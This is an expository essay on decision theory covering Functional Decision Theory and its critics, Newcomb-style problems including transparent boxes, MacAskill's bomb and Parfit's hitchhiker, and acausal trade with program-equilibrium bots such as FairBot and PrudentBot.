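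Kocurek restores coherence differently, by separating the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's. An intuitionist is a logician who won't accept "A or not A" without a proof of one or the other. A classical logician describing an intuitionist's beliefs can give "A or not A" a probability of 1 in the classical sense of "or" and "not", and a lower probability in the intuitionist's sense. These probabilities don't conflict, because the words mean different things. Similarly, an agent can suppose "A and not A" in its own vocabulary while its probabilities obey the standard rules in the theorist's. Supposing something impossible then means imagining that the words mean something else. To find out what would follow, the agent looks for reinterpretations that make the supposition true and checks what else they make true.

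This answers the charge of incoherence, and the agent no longer has to accept that everything follows from an impossible supposition. But it doesn't supply a single answer, because there are a vast number of possible reinterpretations. Kocurek says context determines which are reasonable, so the problem in a sense "lingers". In the example of the two programs, one reinterpretation might change F and G together and another might change F alone. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which assumptions about dependence earn them the most. That might produce a useful graph, but its success wouldn't show that there are facts about impossible situations for it to match.

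### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

If the predictor ran the agent's own algorithm, F, there would be no question of how the predictor's algorithm, G, depends on F, but MacAskill argues that predictors rarely do this. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. It might know how the agent has behaved before, or it might have painted a box in the agent's favourite colour. In each case it can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm. On the natural reading of FDT, these are only statistical correlations, so an FDT agent would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. According to MacAskill, the decision theorist Abram Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill thinks that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed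 to depend on how the predictor worked.

Demski's suggestion looks reasonable for the predictor that bases its forecast on nationality. That predictor fills every Scot's box, so a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent who knows that she is Scottish would take both boxes too, since her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast.

MacAskill has a better case against the sharp line between predictors and mere correlations. Suppose a physical process makes some people take one box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. An FDT agent would take both boxes, as it would smoke in the smoking lesion. Now suppose the process only affects people's choices, and someone who observes it fills the boxes of those it will turn into one-boxers. This observer is a predictor, so the FDT agent presumably takes one box. If we make the observer gradually less intelligent, until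 it is just another link in a physical chain, FDT's advice has to flip at some point. A defender can correctly answer that any theory's advice flips when one option's expected value overtakes another's, but this doesn't explain why the observer's intelligence should affect those values.

MacAskill also denies that there is any fact about which algorithm a system runs. His example is a foreign calculator that works just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Given 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign means in that country what it means here, the calculator is computing the negative of the sum. If the sign marks positive numbers there, the calculator is running the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. He thinks there is nothing further to discover. If the same is true of a predictor's simulation, whether FDT recommends taking one box depends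 on an arbitrary choice of how to read the predictor's symbols.

The notation seems less important than this suggests. Anyone who sees −7336 on the foreign calculator can tell that ours shows 7336, however we read the minus sign. In Newcomb's problem, something physical also connects the prediction to the money. If a machine fills the opaque box whenever the predictor's screen shows a minus sign, the agent needs to know which of its choices goes with a minus sign, but it doesn't need to know what the sign means.

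Systems that match the agent's algorithm by accident are harder to deal with. On most accounts, a physical system runs an algorithm if some mapping links the system's states to the algorithm's steps, and MacAskill points out that there can be very many such mappings. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If it did, an agent supposing that its algorithm returned "two boxes" would also have to suppose that the economy was different, and the value of that difference could far outweigh the money in the boxes.

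Some systems match the agent only roughly, such as its brother or the next version of the same software. The definitions of the functions don't determine whether theirs would return "two boxes" if the agent's did. The natural remedy is to estimate how likely the brother would be to take two boxes if the agent learned that its own function returned "two boxes". Using statistics this way turns FDT into the policy-choosing version of EDT that MacDermott and colleagues recommend. An agent following that theory refuses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because learning that its function returns "smoke" would be evidence that it has the lesion.

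A defender might count only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. But we can change the smoking lesion case so that this restriction doesn't help. Suppose the lesion is harmless, but a program checks who has it, damages their health, and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's function now correlates with another algorithm's output, so under the amended rule the agent should not smoke, even though smoking still does nothing to its health.

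Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the program responds to the lesion and would do the same whatever the agent's function returned. This is surely right, but we know it from how the program works, not from the statistics or the fact that an algorithm is involved. The example shows that we can't build FDT's graph from correlations, but it is not an objection to FDT if someone supplies the right graph.

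Two copies of one program with the same input run the same function, so there is no second function whose change has to be worked out. Some critics therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that FDT never gives advice, but they are close to right about a predictor that works from notes.

### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT is meant to keep most of FDT's advice without settling what an algorithm is or what would follow from a false theorem. The agent starts with whatever CDT recommends. It then looks for processes elsewhere that match its own decision-making, and departs from CDT only if treating a match as real would lead to a better outcome.

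A match is a way of translating between two functions. Let *f* be the agent's function and *g* the function of some other process. They match if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and a reversible relabelling ψ of outputs such that

g(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x))

for the inputs that are relevant to the decision. The two calculators match, with φ leaving the sum alone and ψ reversing the sign. Whether they are "really" running the same algorithm no longer matters.

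The agent can be uncertain about a match. In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be its probability that the predictor's model matches its own decision-making, and let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full if there is no match. CDT recommends both boxes, which it values at $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. If the agent takes one box instead, it expects the million for certain if the match is real, and $1,000,000 × q if it isn't:

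$1,000,000 × p + $1,000,000 × q × (1 − p)

One-boxing is better when p × (1 − q) is more than 0.001. An agent that would otherwise expect an empty box therefore takes one box if it thinks there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that the match is real.

The agent can look for matches the way programmers check whether two pieces of software do the same thing. It can compare their code, or run both on a wide range of inputs and look for differences in their outputs. If someone claims to be a predictor, the agent can examine their record and run randomised trials to check that they aren't relying on a superficial correlation. A predictor that simulates the agent passes, but one that looks for a gene fails, because the gene doesn't change with the agent's decision. The agent also excludes the US economy, since nobody has found a match there that an agent could use.

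An agent can carry out this method without supposing that mathematics is different. But the method also makes FDT a less ambitious theory. Two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches. The method can also fail when a predictor rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option. The agent still treats its own choice as settling what the matched process does, which a CDT agent refuses to do even with an exact twin. Pragmatic FDT specifies when an agent may reason this way, but it gives a CDT agent no new reason to do so.

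### Does CDT suppose the impossible too?

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT has a similar problem. They say that imagining the agent's act changing while its decision function stays the same, as a causal decision theorist does, is like imagining a working calculator displaying 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

But a broken calculator can display 3159, and an agent's hand can slip and take the wrong box. Imagining such malfunctions doesn't require any mathematical fact to be different. As we saw in the twin case, Schwarz denies that a CDT agent has to imagine even a malfunction. He adds that the versions of CDT developed by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't rely on impossible propositions, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

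A weaker form of the charge is that CDT agents rely on hypotheticals they know won't come true, and that this can harm them badly. The man in Death in Damascus refused to pay $1 for a coin that might have saved him, but his trouble starts before the offer. If he expects to stay in Damascus, he expects Death to be there, so Aleppo looks safer, but once he expects to flee to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who popularised the problem, accept that his situation is unstable in this way.

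Joyce has proposed a way to stop the man going round in circles. He adjusts his expectations until neither city looks better. Let *p* be his probability of staying, which is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Counting the $1,000 he saves by staying, a CDT agent calculates:

Stay: $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000

Flee: $1,000,000 × p

The two are equal when *p* is 50.05 percent, at $500,500 each. Joyce's procedure then lets the man decide, and he picks a city using a source of numbers that looks random to him but not to Death. If he used the truly random coin, he would have a 50 percent chance of surviving and a 50 percent chance of saving $1,000, which also comes to $500,500. Since the coin costs a dollar, he turns it down, and he dies because Death predicted which city he would pick.

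A causal decision theorist can defend the refusal by arguing that Death's appointment book is already written, just as the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is already full or empty. The defence is consistent, but many people will find it much harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem. Still, the man's hypotheticals, in which Death makes a mistake, are mathematically possible even though they contradict the story.

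Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, found cases that come closer to the original charge. In a deterministic universe, the laws of nature and the state of the world long ago together entail everything an agent does. An agent that imagines acting differently while the distant past stays the same must therefore imagine different laws. Schwarz discusses two of Ahmed's cases in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. In both, the agent has strong evidence for a deterministic set of laws, S, and must raise or lower its hand. Let D be the claim that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with S, entails that the agent lowers its hand.

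In the case called Past, the agent strongly wants D to be true and also mildly enjoys raising its hand. Nothing it does now affects the world of 10,000 years ago, so a CDT agent raises its hand. Ahmed thinks the agent should obviously lower its hand. Schwarz leans toward raising it, because he thinks D is in effect a prediction, like the one in Newcomb's problem. He also warns that some versions of the story are misleading. If the agent bets on D and someone settles the bet by watching its hand, the payoff depends on what the agent does now, and a CDT agent would take that into account.

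The case called Laws is more troublesome. Raising its hand counts as affirming S and lowering it counts as denying S, and the agent wants to say what is true. A CDT agent holds the distant past fixed and compares:

| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (affirm S) | Certainly wrong | Probably right |
| Lower hand (deny S) | Probably wrong | Certainly right |

If D is true and the agent raises its hand, S must be false, because S and that past would have made it lower its hand. If D is false and the agent lowers its hand, S must also be false. Lowering is better in both columns, so the CDT agent denies the laws it has strong evidence for. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that this is the wrong choice.

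Causal decision theorists have several replies. One draws on Cian Dorr's argument that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently, even though the agent doesn't cause the difference. A version of CDT built on this idea gives the answer Ahmed wants in both cases. Ahmed objects that such a theory is no longer causal, and Schwarz partly agrees. If the agent lowers its hand in Past, nothing good happens as a result, so it is hard to see why that is the better act.

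Schwarz once suggested using impossible worlds to get the right answer in Laws, a proposal that Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren have also developed. So some defenders of CDT have been willing to suppose the impossible, though Schwarz says that this has drawbacks of its own. Williamson and Sandgren also consider whether Laws may not be a genuine decision problem. Joyce takes a similar approach but defends the choice to lower one's hand, and Skyrms's version of CDT gives no answer.

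Schwarz now leans towards saying that there is no fact about what the agent should do in either case, because the kind of supposition that CDT uses may be undefined for the propositions involved. This is similar to his complaint that nobody has explained how an FDT agent should suppose that a function returns something else. The problem arises for a CDT agent when its payoff depends on the laws of nature or on the exact state of the remote past. It arises more often for an FDT agent that knows its own code, because it comes up whenever a predictor uses different code, as in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

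## Transparent boxes and the bomb: choosing against what one can see

In the cases so far, the agent chose without knowing what its twin or its predictor had done. In 2006 Gary Drescher published a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

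A CDT agent takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent also takes both. When the second box was opaque, taking only that box was evidence that it held the million, but once the agent can see the million, its choice provides no further evidence. An FDT agent takes only the box with the million. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes here.

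### Choosing by policy

An agent that chooses by policy compares whole policies instead of single acts. With two things to see and two ways to respond, it has four to compare. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, their expected payoffs are:

| If the million is there | If the million is missing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both boxes | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
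| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take one box | $10,010 |

Suppose the agent leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million and takes both boxes otherwise. There is a 99% chance that the predictor foresees this and fills the box, which contributes 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 to the agent's expected payoff. The other 1% of the time, the predictor gets it wrong, and the agent finds the box empty and takes both, which adds 0.01 × $1,000 = $10.

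Now suppose the agent takes both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor probably foresees that too and leaves the box empty, which contributes 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. One time in a hundred the agent finds the million anyway and takes everything, which adds 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010, for a total of $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".)

Their equations evaluate one response at a time, using an estimate of what the agent would do if it saw an empty box. In a footnote, they say that they prefer to compare whole policies, but that this makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

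Like a CDT or EDT agent, an FDT agent that sees the million believes that the million is there. A CDT or EDT agent then discards every possibility in which the box is empty and compares its acts. An FDT agent instead infers that it is carrying out the part of its policy that covers full boxes, and asks what would happen if that part were to take both boxes. The predictor would probably have foreseen this, and the agent would be looking at an empty box. Considering this hypothetical doesn't contradict the agent's belief that the box is full, because the agent doesn't believe that the hypothetical is true.

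*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that an agent that judges its choices by the probabilities it started with will ignore what it learns. Suppose you expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you taste both and prefer hummus. By your original probabilities, avocado still looks better. Demski replies that, even by those probabilities, the policy "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" beats "eat avocado whatever happens". An agent that chooses a policy therefore still learns from experience, and its choices look odd only when something else depends on a forecast of how it would respond to what it learns.

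### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing by comparing it with philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, where the same choice seems much more sensible. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city if it agrees to withdraw $1,000 for her on arrival. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should it pay once it reaches the city?

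A CDT agent doesn't pay, because it is already safe. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because learning that it was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both can work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, so it usually gets the lift.

The problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes. An agent that reaches the city and keeps its money loses nothing, one that pays loses $1,000, and one that stays in the desert loses $1,000,000. Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff doesn't change which policy is best. The payoffs become $1,001,000, $1,000,000 and $1,000, the same as for taking both boxes when the million is there, taking one box when it is there, and taking both when it is missing. On this scale, a policy of paying is worth $990,010 and one of not paying is worth $11,000. The only difference is that an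 agent left in the desert has nothing to decide, whereas an agent that sees an empty box could still turn down the $1,000.

Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this inconsistent and suggest two explanations. One is that the most vivid image in the box problem is money left on a table, while in the driver problem it is death in the desert. The other is that cheating someone who has saved your life seems wrong. But a CDT agent would also pay if avoiding the guilt of cheating the driver were worth more than $1,000 to it. The problem is supposed to exclude this, since the dollar figures already include everything the agent cares about, but it is hard to imagine cheating a rescuer without feeling guilty. The intuition that one should pay is therefore weaker evidence for FDT than it first seems.

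Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT and EDT agents would commit themselves to FDT's choice, taking one box, if they learned about the transparent boxes before the forecast. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the million was there, although information is normally worth having. An FDT agent needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold, because it does what it would have committed itself to do.

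MacAskill accepts that it can be beneficial to be the kind of agent who keeps such commitments, but he denies that this makes keeping them rational. If we judge characters and acts separately, each by its consequences, it might be best to be someone who pays the driver and still be a mistake to pay her. Demski thinks this distinction doesn't remove the problem. If a CDT agent could choose how to make its decisions in future problems of this kind, it would often choose FDT, whereas an FDT agent would choose to keep FDT. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can want to stop following the correct theory.

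Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want your daughter to follow. MacAskill replies that it depends on what you know. Before the forecast, you would hope she was a one-boxer, but if you could later see what was in the opaque box and she couldn't, you would hope she took both. So the example doesn't settle whether to judge a choice from before or after the forecast.

### MacAskill's bomb

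MacAskill's counterexample makes following the policy fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted, so it can't gain a reputation or any other future benefit from its choice.

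Suppose again that dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. An agent whose policy is to take Right on seeing the bomb nearly always sees one and pays the $100. An agent whose policy is to take Left almost never sees a bomb, so it takes the left box for nothing. It burns to death one time in a trillion trillion, at an expected cost of

$1,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁸

or a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. The policy of taking Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. FDT therefore tells the agent to take the box with the bomb in it.

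MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw, and a commenter on his critique points out that FDT's advice depends on this. If the simulation saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so an agent that sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake. The agent's best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. This policy costs $100 one time in a trillion trillion, which is better than dying equally often, so an FDT agent takes Right. FDT recommends Left only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

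Comments under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of the theory, raise a second problem, which is that the predictor can't always leave an honest note and also be so reliable, because an agent could read the note and do the opposite. The predictor can avoid this by forecasting only what the agent would do if it saw a bomb, just as the predictor with the transparent boxes forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw the million. MacAskill's objection still applies after both repairs.

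He thinks FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what situation it is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. Here the agent knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes the same objection. The benefit of being disposed to take Left is that there will probably be no bomb, but in this case there is one, so an agent that takes Left dies and gains nothing.

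Demski replies that we should judge the agent's policy by the probabilities that define the problem. He compares the critic to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter compares the critic to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it. But the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the outcome, whereas the agent in MacAskill's case is more like someone who boards a plane after hearing that it will crash.

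The same commenter gives a better example, in which a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin. The agent receives $2 if it wins and is asked for $1 if it loses, but the predictor pays the $2 only if it predicts that the agent would pay after losing. An agent that would pay makes an average of 50 cents a round, and an agent that would refuse never receives anything. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, every loser should refuse, because a loser knows that paying will cost $1 and bring nothing. Anyone who thinks that the loser should pay, or that the hitchhiker should, already rejects the principle. MacAskill can answer, as before, that it is good to be someone who pays but irrational to pay.

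Another defence is that the situation almost never arises. Demski says that FDT gives it only a trillion-trillionth of the weight when choosing a policy. He adds that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, so that we can judge how well they do across all the ways it could have gone. This explains why an FDT agent that hasn't yet seen anything can expect to do well. It is less helpful to an agent that has seen the bomb, because that agent can rule out the other possibilities.

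The disagreement also doesn't depend on rarity. One commenter suspects that tiny probabilities of horrible deaths confuse people, and suggests a $1,000 fine instead of the bomb and a less reliable predictor. If the predictor is wrong 1 percent of the time, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, while the policy of taking Right still costs $100. An agent that always takes Left now sees the fine there one time in a hundred, and FDT still requires it to pay $1,000 when it could pay $100. Paying the fine sounds less insane than burning to death, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly. The same reasoning leads an FDT agent to refuse a blackmailer who has already made the threat.

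In practice, an FDT agent would have good reason to take Right. Nobody could be certain that a dead stranger had written truthfully about her methods. If the agent thought beforehand that the chance of finding a bomb unrelated to its policy was more than about 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of taking Left would exceed $100. MacAskill's case requires an agent that is almost completely certain that the predictor is genuine, and that puts this belief ahead of its wish to live.

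### Could the agent be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that the agent knows it will burn, because the agent could be the predictor's simulation, which saw the same bomb and read the same note. If it is the simulation, taking Left will hurt nobody and will lead the predictor to leave the left box empty, so the real person will save $100.

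The essay illustrates this with two identical rooms. A coin toss decided which one you wake in, and you have no memory of how you got there. The box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You can't tell which room you are in, so you should take the box, which is worth $4,950 on average. It would be silly to ask what you should do "given that the coin landed tails", because you don't know that it did.

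The essay applies this to counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin, tells you it landed tails, and asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay after tails. A policy-chooser pays, because paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss. But if the predictor makes its prediction by simulating you, you might be the simulation, and the coin might really have landed heads. Even a CDT agent could pay for that reason, as long as it cared about the real person's money.

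The bomb is harder to explain this way because the stakes are reversed. Imagine a CDT agent that cares only about what happens to the real person and thinks it is equally likely to be anyone who sees the bomb. If it expects to take Right, then both the simulation and the real person see a bomb, so it has an even chance of being either. Switching to Left would save the real person $100 if the agent is the simulation, but kill them if the agent is the real person, so it sticks with Right.

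If the agent expects to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb but the real person almost never does, so an agent who sees one is almost certainly the simulation and does better to take Left. Whichever box the agent expects to take, that expectation would justify taking it, so uncertainty about whether it is the simulation or the real person isn't enough to justify taking Left. For that, the agent has to treat the simulation's choice and the real person's choice as one, as FDT does and CDT does not.

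*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects the uncertainty. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent knows it is conscious, so it knows it isn't the simulation.

Whether we can stipulate this depends on what consciousness is. A comment under MacAskill's critique mentions the view that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. If so, the simulation and the real person would both experience looking at a bomb, and neither could tell from that experience which one it was. If consciousness instead depends on something a simulation lacks, such as a living brain, the agent knows that it is real, and the defence fails.

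A critic who wins this argument still hasn't refuted the case for the policy. Suppose the real person reasons, "I am conscious, so I am real, so I should take Right." An accurate simulation would reason the same way and take Right too, whether or not it felt anything, so the predictor would put a bomb in Left. The real person's reasoning would be sound, but someone who reasons like that will nearly always have to pay the $100.

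The simulation defence therefore requires the agent to believe that it cannot tell from its present experience whether it is the person or the predictor's model of that person. This is uncertainty about one's own situation, like not knowing which of two identical rooms one is in. The defence doesn't require the agent to believe that it is identical with its copies, although *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* also makes the stronger claim that you are both the person and the model, at different times.

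The agent must also care about the real person. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique imagines an agent that cares only about whichever of the two it is. If it is the simulation, it will cease to exist as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, Left will kill it. It should therefore take Right. The commenter, who is sympathetic to UDT, concedes that the theory can't accommodate such selfishness, but doubts that anyone building an AI would want it to have these values.

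FDT itself needs neither the belief nor the concern. In a variant proposed in a comment under the 2025 essay, the predictor carefully analyses the agent's brain instead of simulating it. The agent then has no particular reason to think it might be a simulation, but its choice and the forecast can still depend on the same function. If they do, and the forecast was about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, FDT still recommends Left to an agent that knows it is real and expects to burn.

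## Acausal trade between two agents who can never meet

In Newcomb's problem one party predicts and the other chooses, but in acausal trade each agent does both. The two agents live where neither can affect the other, perhaps in regions of space too far apart for light ever to cross between them. Each works out what the other wants and provides some of it in its own region, because it expects the other to do the same. Neither ever learns whether the other kept its side of the deal.

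### Where the idea came from

The idea of acausal trade predates its name. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they are all equally rational should each choose as if choosing for everyone, which he called "superrationality". LessWrong's reference entry *acausal trade* illustrates this with one of his games. Twenty strangers may each ask for a billion dollars, but a player who asks gets the money only if nobody else does. If they all reason alike, nobody gets the money if they all decide to ask or all decide not to, so each should ask with a probability of one in twenty. There is then about a 38 percent chance that exactly one player asks.

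In Leslie's (1991) bird-killing example, the clone is in the other half of a universe with two matching halves. Leslie said explicitly that "quasi-causing" the clone's throw is not true causation.

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, discussed Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma together while arguing that a mechanical universe leaves room for genuine choice. He argued that a player should cooperate in a single round of the dilemma because if cooperating is right for one player, it is right for the other. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he added that the person you help need not be the person who helps you. Your decision to help one stranger may mirror a second stranger's decision to help you, even if you have already received that help.

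Drescher's players are alike, or at least are solving the same problem. Acausal trade does not require this. According to LessWrong, the partners can have different minds and goals, and neither has to know that the other exists.

It isn't clear who coined the phrase "acausal trade". *Acausal trade* (Fox, 2012), a LessWrong wiki article dated 12 March 2012, already covers the standard objections, so people had presumably been arguing about the idea for a while. Stuart Armstrong, who has written about it at length, came later. In *Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017), he opens a series of posts by admitting that he had never really understood the concept.

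### How the trade is supposed to work

An agent first has to conclude that a suitable partner probably exists. Someone might tell it so, but in the more interesting cases it has to estimate the probability itself. For instance, it might reason that intelligence helps with almost any goal, so other highly intelligent agents have probably arisen somewhere.

Next the agent has to model its partner's values and policy, and look for an exchange that benefits both. LessWrong gives a toy example with two algorithms, T and S. T's goals take a lot of time to achieve, while S's take a lot of space. If T runs in a universe with abundant space but little time, it can't do much for its own goals, but it can do a great deal for S's by running a copy of S. S can do the same for T in a universe with abundant time.

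Finally, the agent has to check that the partner's giving depends on its own. If the partner would give regardless, or would never give, the agent does better to keep its resources. Most of the difficulty lies in this check, which can be quantified.

### The one-third condition

Suppose that agents A and B can each give up 10 units of what they value to create 30 units of what the other values. A's payoffs are:

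| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 20 | −10 |
| A keeps | 30 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the twins' but between strangers. Let *p* be the probability that B gives in A's hypothetical where A gives, and let *q* be the probability that B gives in the one where A keeps. Giving is worth 30p − 10 to A, and keeping is worth 30q. So A should give only if

p − q > 1/3

A CDT agent never gives when B is out of reach, because it assumes that its choice can't change the probability that B gives. An FDT agent gives if it thinks B's choice depends strongly enough on the output of the agent's own decision function.

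A may also doubt that B exists. Let *e* be the probability that B exists, and let *d* be the amount by which A's giving raises the probability that B gives, if B does exist. The condition becomes

e × d > 1/3

If B has a 50% chance of existing, *d* must be more than two thirds. If that chance is one in three or less, A should keep its 10 units even if B would copy A's choice perfectly.

When the terms are better, a weaker link between the players is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Drescher used in his talk, the players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Cooperating in this game is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of the other's cooperation by more than 1 in 99. An argument that two players are linked strongly enough to cooperate in Drescher's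 game may therefore be far too weak to justify a trade of 10 units for 30.

Several facts that might seem to support a trade don't show that the one-third threshold is met. Suppose A is certain that B exists and knows that B gives 80 percent of the time regardless of what A does. Then keeping is worth 24 units to A and giving is worth only 14, because A's giving doesn't make B more likely to give.

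Similar psychology doesn't establish *d* either. A and B might both give 80 percent of the time but decide for unrelated reasons, in which case *d* is zero. A needs a better than one-in-three chance that the same reasoning settles both choices. LessWrong points out that humans know other humans have similar goals, problems and minds. That is good evidence that partners exist, which bears on *e*, but it does much less to establish *d*.

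Shared ancestry is more misleading because it can produce a strong correlation. Suppose A and B come from the same lineage but don't know which one. Half of all lineages have a temperament that makes their members give 90 percent of the time, and the other half have one that makes their members give 10 percent of the time. A should put the chance that B gives at 82 percent if it learns that it has given, and at 18 percent if it learns that it has kept. The difference is 64 percentage points, so an EDT agent gives.

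An FDT agent treats an inherited temperament that works this way like the lesion in the smoking problem. B's temperament comes from their ancestors, and A's deliberation doesn't affect it. Even the EDT agent changes its mind if it learns which lineage it belongs to, since B's chance of giving is then 90 percent or 10 percent whatever A does.

Drescher acknowledged that his argument applies only when everyone involved is perfectly rational and knows that the others are too. He hoped that some weaker link would hold between people of limited rationality, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question.

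### Two agents modelling each other

If A and B are not alike, something other than resemblance has to produce *d*. The usual proposal is that each agent gives only if it predicts that the other will give. But A's choice then depends on what B would do, which depends on what A would do. If A simulates B, the simulated B has to simulate A, which has to simulate B again, and the computation never finishes.

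Game theorists have a way to stop this regress when the agents are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program to play for it. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both do well, and neither can gain by submitting something else. But if one of them renames a single variable, the programs no longer match and both defect, so this approach doesn't help strangers who have never agreed on the exact code.

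*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) describes a program called FairBot that can cope with such differences. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to wait for each other forever, or to find no proof and defect. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

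1. If there is a proof of C, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so C will be true.
2. The proof system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if C is provable, then C".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, says that a system which proves "if C is provable, then C" also proves C.
4. So a proof of C exists. FairBot finds it and cooperates.

Neither program simulates the other, so there is no regress. Two FairBots written by different people in different programming languages also cooperate. As long as the proof system proves no falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

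However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could defect without risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. The added requirement resembles the final check in an acausal trade, in which the agent gives only if its partner's giving is conditional.

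These results rest on strong assumptions. Each program must have the other's exact code, and the code it reads must be the code that runs. Their proof systems must be sound and able to reason about one another. The idealised version also sets no time limit on the search for a proof. In 2019, however, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, published a version of Löb's theorem that covers programs with limited resources, provided the limits are large enough.

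For acausal trade, the most important assumption is that each agent has the other's exact code. In a program game, each program receives a copy of the other through an ordinary causal channel. A CDT player who expects to face FairBot has reason to submit FairBot too, because its submission affects what the other program reads and does. Agents in separate universes have no such channel, so A has to guess B's code. If the guess is wrong, a proof about the guessed code establishes nothing about B.

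Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is a FairBot with a correct copy of A's code, and that otherwise B's choice has nothing to do with A's. Then *d* is at most 0.2, which is below the required one third, so A should keep its 10 units. The theorem shows that two agents can coherently make their cooperation conditional on each other's, but it doesn't help them reach that threshold.

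### Cheating, choosing a partner and setting a price

The most common objection is that each agent would cheat. Once B has committed, A could back out at the last moment, and B would never find out. The reply on LessWrong is that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this change of mind too and kept its own resources.

The reply works only if B predicts A accurately enough. Suppose B gives if and only if it predicts that A will, and is equally accurate whether or not A gives. In the 10-for-30 trade, A should then give only if B's accuracy is above two thirds. In Newcomb's problem, 50.05 percent was enough, and the agent also had a record of past forecasts. Here A has never observed B, so it has to estimate B's accuracy from what it can deduce about B.

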